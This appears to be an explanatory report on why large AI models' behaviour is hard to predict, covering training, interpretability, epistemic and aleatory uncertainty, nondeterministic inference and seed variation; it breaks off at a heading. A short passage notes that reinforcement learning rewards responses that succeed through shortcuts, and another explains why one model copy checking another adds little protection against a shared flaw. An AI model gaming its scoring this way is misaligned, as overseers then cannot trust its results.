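# Why the behaviour of large AI models is uncertain: trained systems, limited interpretability, and the gap between tests and use

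## How a large model is made and what its makers know about it

Large AI models are computer systems whose behaviour comes from numbers, usually billions of them, that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data. The best known are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more of it. The companies that make these models can describe the adjusting procedure exactly, but they generally cannot predict how the finished model will respond to a situation nobody has tried on it, and often they cannot explain its response afterwards. Researchers disagree about how deep this uncertainty goes and how much of it better science could remove. Much of the disagreement stems from the unusual way these models are made.

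### Layers of simple arithmetic

A language model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple calculations loosely based on the structure of the brain. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from the academic research group Bau Lab, gives a small example. A layer of three neurons receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. The first neuron multiplies them by its own weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.67. The second and third neurons use different weights and get 1.57 and −3.02. This layer also changes any negative total to zero, so the next layer receives 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

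Those three outputs are activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are called its parameters, though people in the field often call them all "weights".

Software prepares text for such a network by cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through the network's layers. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates attention layers, where information from earlier tokens flows into the current one, with layers that process each position separately. The network then produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token.

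Andrej Karpathy's February 2026 post *microgpt* fits all of this, including training, into 200 lines of Python. His model has 4,192 parameters and generates plausible first names. Karpathy says that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1.6 billion parameters and that current models have hundreds of billions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says the number can reach trillions. According to Karpathy, the large systems differ from his in scale and in a great deal of engineering, but the core algorithm is the same. So they are not hard to understand because of some exotic or secret step in the algorithm.

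### One training step

Nobody knows how to pick good parameter values directly, so training starts from random ones. The procedure takes a piece of text, has the network assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and compares them with the actual next token. The penalty for a bad prediction, called the loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

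Next comes a question about every parameter in turn: if this one number went up slightly, how much would the loss change? The full list of answers is the gradient, written ∇L, and an algorithm called backpropagation works it all out in a single backward pass through the network. Then every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The procedure then repeats with the next piece of text.

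The arithmetic of training is simple for a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose the model predicts whether the letter "u" comes after a "q" in a list of names, and computes the probability of "u" as p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Start at θ = 0, which gives even odds. The first name is Quentin, so "u" is correct and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. When "u" is correct, the gradient is p − 1, which here is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.5 to θ. The model now gives "u" a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.47. A second name with "qu" raises θ to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. If the first name had been Tariq, where no "u" follows the "q", the gradient would have been +0.5 and θ would have fallen to −0.5.

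If we run this with small steps over a long list in which "u" follows "q" nine times out of ten, θ drifts towards 2.2. At that value p is 0.9, and the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Nobody typed in the value 2.2 or a rule about "q" and "u". It is easy to see what the 2.2 is for because θ is the model's only parameter. A parameter's role is harder to see in a real network, because the gradient for each parameter depends on the current values of the others, and most parameters take part in predictions about every subject that the training text covers.

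Karpathy's script trains for 1,000 steps, using one name per step. The loss starts near 3.3, the level of pure guessing among 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name), and ends around 2.37. By then the model produces strings such as "karia" that merely resemble names. A commercial developer uses millions of tokens per step and trillions in total, and runs thousands of processors for months.

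### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

This long first stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues documents. The model has no particular tendency to answer questions or to refuse dangerous requests. Two further stages turn it into an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers swap the general text for curated conversations that show how a good assistant replies, and carry on training. The update rule does not change at all. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and people, another model or a checking program score them. The simplest version of the update is

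θ ← θ + η · r · ∇log p(response)

where r is the score. If r is 1, this is the same step that fine-tuning would have taken with that response as its example; if r is −1, it is the same step backwards. Karpathy's way of putting it is that the model still trains on documents, only now the documents are made of its own tokens.

The score in that formula is a single number for the whole response and does not reflect how the model produced it. Training therefore reinforces a response that scored well by luck or by a shortcut as strongly as one that earned the same score through sound work, unless the designers of the scoring found a way to tell them apart.

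### What developers choose and what they do not write

Developers choose a model's architecture, objective and optimisation settings, and they carefully filter and mix its training data. They also write or commission the example conversations and design the scoring. Mistakes in the settings can waste millions of dollars, so teams run smaller trials before a large one. The company keeps all of this on record. Sean Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that even where outsiders know little about a commercial model, the facts of its training are "knowable and known", though the knowledge may be spread across many employees.

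No one writes the rules that a finished model follows. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. His example is a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Someone who wants to know why the tip button appears can find the responsible line of code and change it to remove the button. Ordinary programs also surprise the people who write them, but the cause can usually be traced to an instruction that a person wrote.

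A language model also runs on code, but the code alone does not explain its responses. If someone replaces the file of names used to train Karpathy's 200-line program with a file of city names or short poems, and changes nothing else, training yields a model that produces city names or poems. The code is identical in each case, so whatever makes the model put "u" after "q" must be in the parameters, which no programmer set.

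In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares training a neural network with normal software engineering. Programmers start with a goal and write source code, which humans can read, and a compiler turns that code into a binary, the raw instructions that the machine runs. Training goes straight from the goal to the equivalent of the binary.

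| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Goal or design document | Training objective |
| Source code | No counterpart |
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Program state while it runs | Activations |

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early statement of the programme, proposed studying the connections between neurons and looking for meaningful algorithms in the weights. Older work on explaining AI systems mostly related inputs to outputs, for example to explain why a system denied a loan to one person and not to another (The Transmitter, *Trading places*). Olah said in a November 2024 interview that he and his colleagues used the newer name to distinguish their work from methods that highlight which part of a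 photograph led a network to answer "dog" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Such a highlight may show what was important to the answer, but it doesn't show what algorithm produced it.

### "Grown more than built"

In the same interview, Olah said that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," a comparison that has since become the standard way to explain this to outsiders. He pictures the architecture as a scaffold and the training objective as the light that the structure on it grows towards. In an earlier interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he had pointed out that people can train a network to translate text or classify images, although no human knows how to write a program that does either job nearly as well.

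Amodei's essay quotes a favourite saying of Olah's, that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares developers to gardeners. A grower chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, and a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but neither chooses the exact form that results. Later in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". Their online *Resources for Chapter 2* grant that AIs are code running on computers, but say they still break many assumptions people bring to human inventions. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, uses almost the same words as Olah in TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. People who build these models and two of the writers most opposed to building them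 further thus agree on this description, though they agree on very little else.

The popular description of models as "grown" puts the boundary of human control in roughly the right place, since developers control the conditions of training but not the mechanisms that come out of it. Trott notes that the verb also leaves room for the people involved, because a farmer grows tomatoes and tomatoes also grow. Still, the description probably makes developers sound more passive than they are. Quanta Magazine compares researchers during training to a gardener watching a tomato plant. This describes a single pre-training run reasonably well, but it is a poor description of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where developers look at what the model does and train it again to do something else.

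The larger trouble with the comparison concerns access. Olah had listed the differences himself, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells at a time, and will lose even those when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Someone who studies a network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and come back the next day to find the same neurons unchanged. Maps of the brain's wiring, where they exist at all, lack the strength of each connection; in a network all the strengths are there to read. The researcher can silence a neuron, force it to a chosen value, or rewrite one connection and leave the rest as they were. It is even possible, as Quanta Magazine describes, to record activations while the model handles one prompt and paste them in while it handles another. And laboratories on different continents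 can work on exact copies of the same model, which no two biologists have ever been able to do with a brain. (This holds for anyone who has the weights. Users of a commercial model normally see only its outputs.)

A network is therefore much easier to inspect than a tomato plant, and the word "grown" tends to obscure that. Trott's main reservation about the word is that newcomers can't learn from it what exactly is unknown. He recalls a reviewer who objected to one of his papers because the field already knows, more or less, how transformer language models work. In one sense the reviewer was right, since the objective, the update rule and every operation between input and output are known. But Trott identifies two things that are still unknown. The first is why training on next-word prediction produces abilities that nobody explicitly trained for, and which abilities to expect. The second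 is how particular weights produce the behaviour that people observe. A complete printout of the parameters answers neither question, and Quanta Magazine bluntly rates the chances of using one to predict a model's response to a new prompt as poor.

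## Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Most of the uncertainty about how a model will respond to a new prompt is what risk analysts call epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence or better theory could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is what an analyst treats as chance within a given description of the world, and it remains even when the analyst knows everything in that description. For example, a gambler who knows that a die is fair still can't predict the next roll. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces "epistemic" to the Greek word for knowledge and "aleatoric", the usual spelling in machine learning, to the Latin word for rolling dice.

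Real decisions usually involve both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners' uncertainty about whether he was inside was mainly epistemic, because the answer was already a fact that they did not know. Whether the raid would succeed seemed to depend more on chance. They relate this distinction to an old dispute about probability, which frequentists treat as the long-run rate of an event and Bayesians as a person's degree of belief. Fox and Ulkumen think most people have both intuitions.

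### Nuclear waste and expert judgement

Safety analysts needed the distinction because they had to estimate the probability of events too rare for anyone to measure their frequency. One example is the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store in New Mexico for waste from the American nuclear weapons programme. Regulations required analysts to assess its safety over 10,000 years. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts treated possible disruptions to the site during that period as matters of chance, and handled separately their own uncertainty about the correct values of many of the inputs to the calculation.

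Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, also used hazardous waste as the main example, in discussing how to question experts about quantities that nobody can measure precisely. Hora held that the goals of a risk study should decide which uncertainties are classed as aleatory and which as epistemic. To see why this classification matters, suppose an analyst asks a geologist how likely it is that someone will drill into a waste store within a century, and she says 30%. She may mean that companies drill in such places at a steady, well-known rate, which works out at 30%. Or she may be 70% sure that the rock holds nothing worth drilling for, and think drilling almost certain if she is wrong. A survey of the rock would be very informative in the second case but useless in the first.

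According to guidance on expert judgement from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, Hora showed that analysts should separate the two kinds of uncertainty with conditional probabilities, and that doing so can strongly affect the results. Here the analyst would ask what the drilling rate might be, and then how likely drilling is at each possible rate. The guidance also lists other names for aleatory uncertainty ("stochastic", "type A" or "irreducible") and epistemic uncertainty ("subjective", "type B" or "reducible").

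### The analyst's description decides what counts as chance

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines the two kinds of uncertainty from the point of view of the person building the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if that person sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they see no such possibility. Chabridon (2020), lecturing on the paper, calls the division more a matter of the analyst's choice than of nature. The standard example is a coin toss. Most people treat it as chance, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than by guessing.

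Earthquake risk is a more serious example. A US committee of earthquake specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, had recommended that hazard studies keep epistemic and aleatory uncertainty rigorously apart. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review panel doubted that there was a unique way to separate them. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as random events that occur at a constant average rate throughout a region. The analyst could instead model individual faults, whose locations, orientations and states of stress are almost all unknown. Both models give about the same average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty because it includes many unknown facts that the simpler model leaves out and treats as chance. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* states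 the general rule that the more an analyst simplifies, the larger the aleatory share and the smaller the epistemic share.

The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. The committee had partly conceded this in its report by acknowledging that leading probability theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, recognised only uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

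Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a customer-service model quotes the wrong refund in half of its conversations. An analyst who records only whether each answer is right will describe the errors as random. A colleague who also records the language finds that the model is always wrong in Portuguese and always right in English, and that half of the customers write in Portuguese. The colleague can therefore predict the same model's errors from the language each customer uses.

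### Splitting the uncertainty about a failure

Once an analyst has settled on a description, the split becomes exact. Let X be 1 if a model fails at a task and 0 if it does not, and let p be the rate at which it fails. Variance is the standard measure of how spread out a quantity is, and if the analyst knew p, the variance of X would be p(1 − p). Usually she does not know p. She has a set of possible values with a probability for each, and her forecast of failure is their average, E[p]. Since X is always 0 or 1, its variance depends only on this forecast:

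Var(X) = E[p] − (E[p])²

Subtracting E[p²] and adding it back gives

Var(X) = (E[p] − E[p²]) + (E[p²] − (E[p])²) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the aleatory part, the variance she expects to remain after she learns the true rate. Var(p) is the epistemic part, her uncertainty about the rate.

Three analysts can all forecast a 50% chance of failure and be in very different positions:

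| What the analyst knows about p | Forecast | Aleatory part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| It is 0 or 1, with equal odds | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| It is between 0 and 1, all values equally likely | 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 |

If p is 0 or 1, the model either always fails or never does, and a single test shows which. Even a million tests would leave the forecast for the next use at 50% if p is exactly 0.5. The analyst who considers all values of p equally likely learns something from every test, but less each time. The first result moves her forecast to 67% or 33% and cuts the epistemic part of her uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.056. Further tests shrink that part towards zero, leaving the aleatory part, which depends on the true rate.

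Most practical cases resemble this last one. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, say that the two kinds often coexist and interact in engineering. For example, an engineer treats the wind on a building as random but has to estimate its statistics from historical data. Li and colleagues therefore regard the uncertainty in the engineer's model of the wind as epistemic, since the model improves as the records grow.

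The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty doesn't matter for a single bet with no chance to learn anything first. The National Academies panel illustrated this with a coin that someone flips and covers. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic afterwards, but a rational person should accept the same odds at both times.

The difference does matter when an event can happen more than once. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered this the more important reason to keep the two kinds apart, because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. The formula shows how. If two uses of a model are independent once the rate is given, the probability that both fail is

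E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

If p is known to be 0.5, both uses fail 25% of the time. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both fail 50% of the time, because the second use always has the same outcome as the first.

The effect is much bigger for rare failures. Suppose a developer has a second copy of a model check the first, so that harm occurs only if both fail. If each copy fails independently once in 1,000 uses, they fail together once in a million. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a flaw which makes it fail at this task every time, and that otherwise it never fails. The forecast for one copy is unchanged, but the chance that both fail is now also 1 in 1,000, so the second copy adds no protection. PBL describes the same mechanism in surveys of emissions, where one poorly known parameter affects every member of a population in the same way and acts as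 a systematic error. Copies of a language model have identical weights, so a mistaken belief about one copy applies to all of them.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, shows both kinds of uncertainty across the whole range of outcomes, whereas a variance reduces each to a single number. The horizontal axis gives the possible outcomes, and the vertical axis gives the probability that the result will be at or below each one. If the analyst knows the odds, the plot is a single rising curve, but if the analyst knows them only within limits, it has two curves, and the true curve lies somewhere between them.

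Say that a model gives a dangerous answer somewhere between once and three times in every 1,000 requests, and that it is about to handle 1,000 of them. Such a range can come from testing, though tests that found no failures can set only its upper limit. The ordinary formula for independent trials then gives these points on the two curves:

| Dangerous answers in 1,000 requests | Probability if the rate is 3 in 1,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
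|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 37% |
| At most two | 42% | 92% |
| At most five | 92% | over 99% |

The gap between the columns reflects epistemic uncertainty. If testers established that the rate was 2 in 1,000, the box would narrow to a single curve, with a 68% probability of at most two dangerous answers. That curve would still rise gradually from left to right because of aleatory uncertainty, since the number of dangerous answers can vary between batches even when the rate is known.

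A p-box doesn't show which rates inside the range are more likely, and some statisticians object to this. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. An analyst who agrees with them would give each possible rate a probability and average over them all to produce a single curve. This is simpler, and it uses whatever the analyst knows about which rates are plausible. But a reader who sees only the averaged curve can't tell how much of the uncertainty further testing would remove, so the analyst has to report the probabilities of the rates as well.

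### A model's uncertainty and people's uncertainty about it

Most machine-learning papers with "uncertainty" in the title are about a model's confidence in its own answer, rather than the uncertainty about model behaviour that this report covers. They often aim to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. In its account, aleatory uncertainty arises when the data are noisy or a question has several valid answers. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model lacks knowledge, for example when a model trained mainly on English text has to handle a language with little written material.

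The mathematics has the same form as the variance formula, with entropy, another measure of spread, in place of variance:

H(y | x, D) = E[H(y | x, w)] + I(y; w | x, D)

Here x is the question, y the answer, D the training data and w the parameters. The middle term averages over all the parameter settings that the data leave plausible. It measures the spread that would persist even if one knew the right parameters, so it is the aleatory part. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much someone would learn about the parameters by seeing the answer. It is large when plausible versions of the model give different answers.

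This formula describes a predictor's uncertainty about the right answer to a question. The behaviour of large AI models is uncertain in the sense that the people who build, test and use them are unsure what the models will do. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. A model asked to call a coin toss may give "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each, which is as unsure as it can be between two answers, but an engineer who reads those probabilities knows exactly how it behaves on that prompt. Another model may give a probability of 99% to an invented court case, to the surprise of everyone who tested it.

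These are easy to confuse when reading results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, and found that larger models tended to produce lower uncertainty estimates. This finding is about how confident models are in their answers, and it gives no reason to think that people can predict larger models better.

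### Fixed weights and a missing derivation

A model whose developer has stopped training it and published the weights fits this vocabulary awkwardly. With earthquakes and wind, analysts lack data about the world. Here anyone can download every number, and the rules for combining the numbers are public too. Sampling adds chance when the software picks a token, but the function that produces the token probabilities is fixed and known. (Even the sampling is chance only under a certain description. The software normally gets its random numbers from a formula with a starting value called a seed, and someone who knew the seed could work out every pick in advance.)

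Running a model on one prompt is enough to find its output probabilities for that prompt. It is harder to establish a claim about many prompts, such as "this model never explains how to make a nerve agent". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts that are 100 tokens long, and nobody will ever run more than a vanishing fraction of them. Whether the claim is true follows logically from the model's weights, but no known derivation is short enough to carry out.

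Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. It conflicts with the usual theory of rational belief, which requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows. She could never be 10% confident that some far-off digit of π is a 7, because the digit follows from the definition of π. By the same standard, she would have to be certain what a published network does. In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, that a person's probabilities need only be consistent with the logical facts she has worked out.

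Hacking's proposal permitted such probabilities but left open what makes one a good estimate. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues offered an answer in "Logical Induction" (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, where a bet pays out if someone proves the statement. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose no efficient method predicts certain distant digits of π. A trader could then profit if the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" well above or below 10%, so a reasonable market has to settle at 10%. This uncertainty comes entirely from limits on computation, since the digits of π are not random.

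Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets their criterion. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it cannot help predict how a particular network will behave. But it gives a principled reason to speak of "a 5% probability that this fixed model has a dangerous flaw". In the variance formula, p may be a mathematical fact about a set of published numbers, and Var(p) then measures how far people are from having worked it out.

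Statistical tests are valid even for a fixed function if testers draw their prompts at random from a large collection. The randomness comes from the draw, and the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole collection. Testers learn nothing about kinds of prompts that the collection leaves out. They may also not know what people will type into the model once it is in use. This is missing knowledge about the world, and they cannot derive it from the weights.

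### Why outputs vary even without sampling

Sampling is not the only source of chance in a model's output. A developer can turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text on different runs, including for people who run an open model on their own hardware.

Horace He and colleagues explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). Computers store such numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. If we add 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtract 10^20, we get 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If we subtract 10^20 from itself first and then add 0.1, we get 0.1. The team added the same eight numbers in randomly shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

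The Thinking Machines team traced the variation to batching. A server handles requests in groups to save time, and the size of the group affects how the software divides up its long additions. When the server is busy, the groups are larger, so the rounding changes slightly. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, this can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the changed text. Many engineers had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors happen to finish. The team showed that this could not be the main cause by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and getting results that agreed to the last bit.

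Thinking Machines points out that the server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. The variation is random to a single user, who cannot see other people's requests, but an operator with a log of all the traffic could in principle reproduce every output. The same physical process is therefore aleatory in the user's description but not in the operator's, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account implies.

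The team also wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the group. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that their code runs Qwen3-8B, an open model, deterministically. This makes experiments repeatable, which is useful to researchers, but it makes it little easier to predict how a model will respond to a prompt it has not received before.

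### Is the two-way division too crude?

Ou and colleagues, who measure uncertainty in language models, call the division between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty "too crude" because it combines different mechanisms, so developers cannot tell where a particular variation came from. They propose four sources of uncertainty: the input, which may be ambiguous or oddly phrased; the model's parameters; the probabilities the model assigns to each token; and the decoding process that turns those probabilities into text.

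Nguyen-Hien and colleagues complain that researchers apply the labels "epistemic" and "aleatory" inconsistently. For example, a request to "write a post announcing a new post-doc position" leaves the length, tone and audience open, so a model's responses vary widely. Hou and colleagues (2024) classed this kind of uncertainty as aleatory because it comes from the data. Yet they also proposed to reduce it by asking the user what she meant, and aleatory uncertainty is by definition irreducible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call any uncertainty epistemic if an experiment could reduce it, so the label would depend on which experiments are available. An experiment here could be a clarifying question, a document search or a change to the parameters.

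This criticism is right about how the labels are used, but it leaves the case for the division mostly intact. Ou and colleagues classify variation by where it enters the system, which doesn't tell someone making a decision about a model which uncertainties more work could reduce. For example, their single entry for decoding covers variation from both rounding and sampling. The operator can remove the rounding variation by rewriting some routines, but can remove the sampling variation only by giving up the variety it produces. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defended the division for this practical reason, since it shows which uncertainties could be reduced. Chabridon adds that the division makes an analysis more transparent to decision-makers.

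The National Academies earthquake panel was more sceptical, but it too found a case in which the prospect of learning more should influence a decision. Citing earlier work by Daniele Veneziano, it said that a builder can rely on today's average estimate of the hazard if that estimate is unlikely to change during the project's life, but should be more cautious if it may well change. A later estimate above the legal limit would force an expensive retrofit, whereas a lower one would save very little. A company that builds its products around a poorly understood model faces a similarly lopsided risk, because research after the launch may reveal a failure rate that the company cannot accept.

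The practical defence has a weak point. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition depends on whether the analyst sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, so calling uncertainty "epistemic" involves predicting what research can achieve. That prediction is easy for a refund error that depends on the customer's language, because a slightly longer log is enough to reduce the uncertainty. It is much harder for a general statement about a network with hundreds of billions of parameters. The weights contain everything needed to settle such a statement, but there may be no derivation much shorter than running the model on every prompt.

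## The case that behaviour cannot be derived from code, data or weights

Many researchers think that no short derivation of a large AI model's behaviour from its code, data or weights is within reach today. The kind of derivation they mean is first-principles prediction, which is working out a system's behaviour from its known parts and laws before observing it. Engineers routinely do this for bridges, using the properties of steel and the laws of mechanics to calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it.

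The dispute is about how much of a model's behaviour people can feasibly work out in advance, and the case does not depend on anything mysterious happening inside the network. In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Kim (2024) argues that a network's numbers and the rules for combining them fully determine its output, and that having many numbers does not create a new force or agency. She still accepts that outputs are hard to predict, because there are so many operations and new data keep coming in.

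### Many networks pass the same test

Training scores only a network's outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways have the same loss. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "underspecification" to mean that many different trained models satisfy the same training and test criteria.

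One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with only two parameters. β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days an infection lasts. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 and D = 10 just as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair, 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the epidemic, and with the second, less than 5%. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search. A forecaster can find out which pair is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious, but it is far less obvious what to measure in a network with millions of parameters.

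D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines, among other things, the starting values of the parameters. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger, pre-trained classifier, from the same starting point. They then ran stress tests, including photographs with heavy digital corruption and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

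| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the corrupted ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, where all the ResNet-50 copies scored nearly the same, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the pictures on average. Scores do not always vary widely between copies, though, and on ObjectNet they were all similarly low.

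Flawed data is another common cause of such failures. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so any well-trained model would have used them, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. Underspecification differs because the same data and code can produce one model with a fault and another without it. The team showed this with BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They made 100 versions that judged how similar two sentences are, with test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked how closely each version's associations between professions and gender followed the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so the versions relied on stereotypes to very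 different degrees, which could not be seen from their test scores.

### Seed variation in language models

Those experiments are six years old, and nobody outside the large companies can repeat them on a current commercial model. Even the newer evidence comes from small models, because training many copies of a large one costs too much.

The main resource is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 training runs with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely stable across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, and in both the loss had visibly spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between models, measured by Cohen's κ, settled at about 0.5, where 1 means two models always choose the same answer and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. Some of the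 disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small get many of the questions wrong.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses the same runs to compare the models' next-token probabilities. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds, but the smallest models' did not. Predictions converged on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the", while on rare words they were further apart at the end of training than before it began.

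A model may learn some abilities fully or not at all, depending on the random values it starts training from. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions, and repeated this for 80 random seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mix, the models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When the team repeated this with a model three times the size, every copy learned the format. Zhao and colleagues conclude that when an ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain size, the share of seeds that produce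 it may have been rising steadily as models grew.

The point in training at which a model gains an ability also varies. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested the PolyPythias models on continuing a repeated sequence. A few of the small models never learned to do it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. The ability arrived when certain attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that select which earlier tokens to use, began to select the right ones. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before this change, that version could do most of the task.

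These results give some hope of predicting models from their training plans, because larger models were more alike in three of the studies and commercial models are hundreds of times larger. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found variation that is harder to dismiss, although in a toy setting. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical model scored 89% on new examples of this kind, but on examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% depending on the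 pre-training seed. Picking the models with the lowest loss worked no better than picking at random.

Yang and Park also tried to repair two of the poor models. Training them to copy a good model's outputs made their outputs match more closely but left accuracy on mixed examples at about 7%. Training them to copy the good model's internal activations raised that accuracy to 27% or 28%. So two models can respond almost identically to familiar text but turn out very differently after the same further training. This matters for commercial assistants because they all go through further training.

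Anyone who had the seed, the code, the data and the same hardware could in principle reproduce the weights exactly. But they would have to run the training, and then they could simply observe the resulting model. Underspecification is therefore an obstacle to deriving particular behaviours from code and data, but not from the weights, because training has by then produced one of the many networks that would have passed the same tests.

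### Two ways to add on a clock

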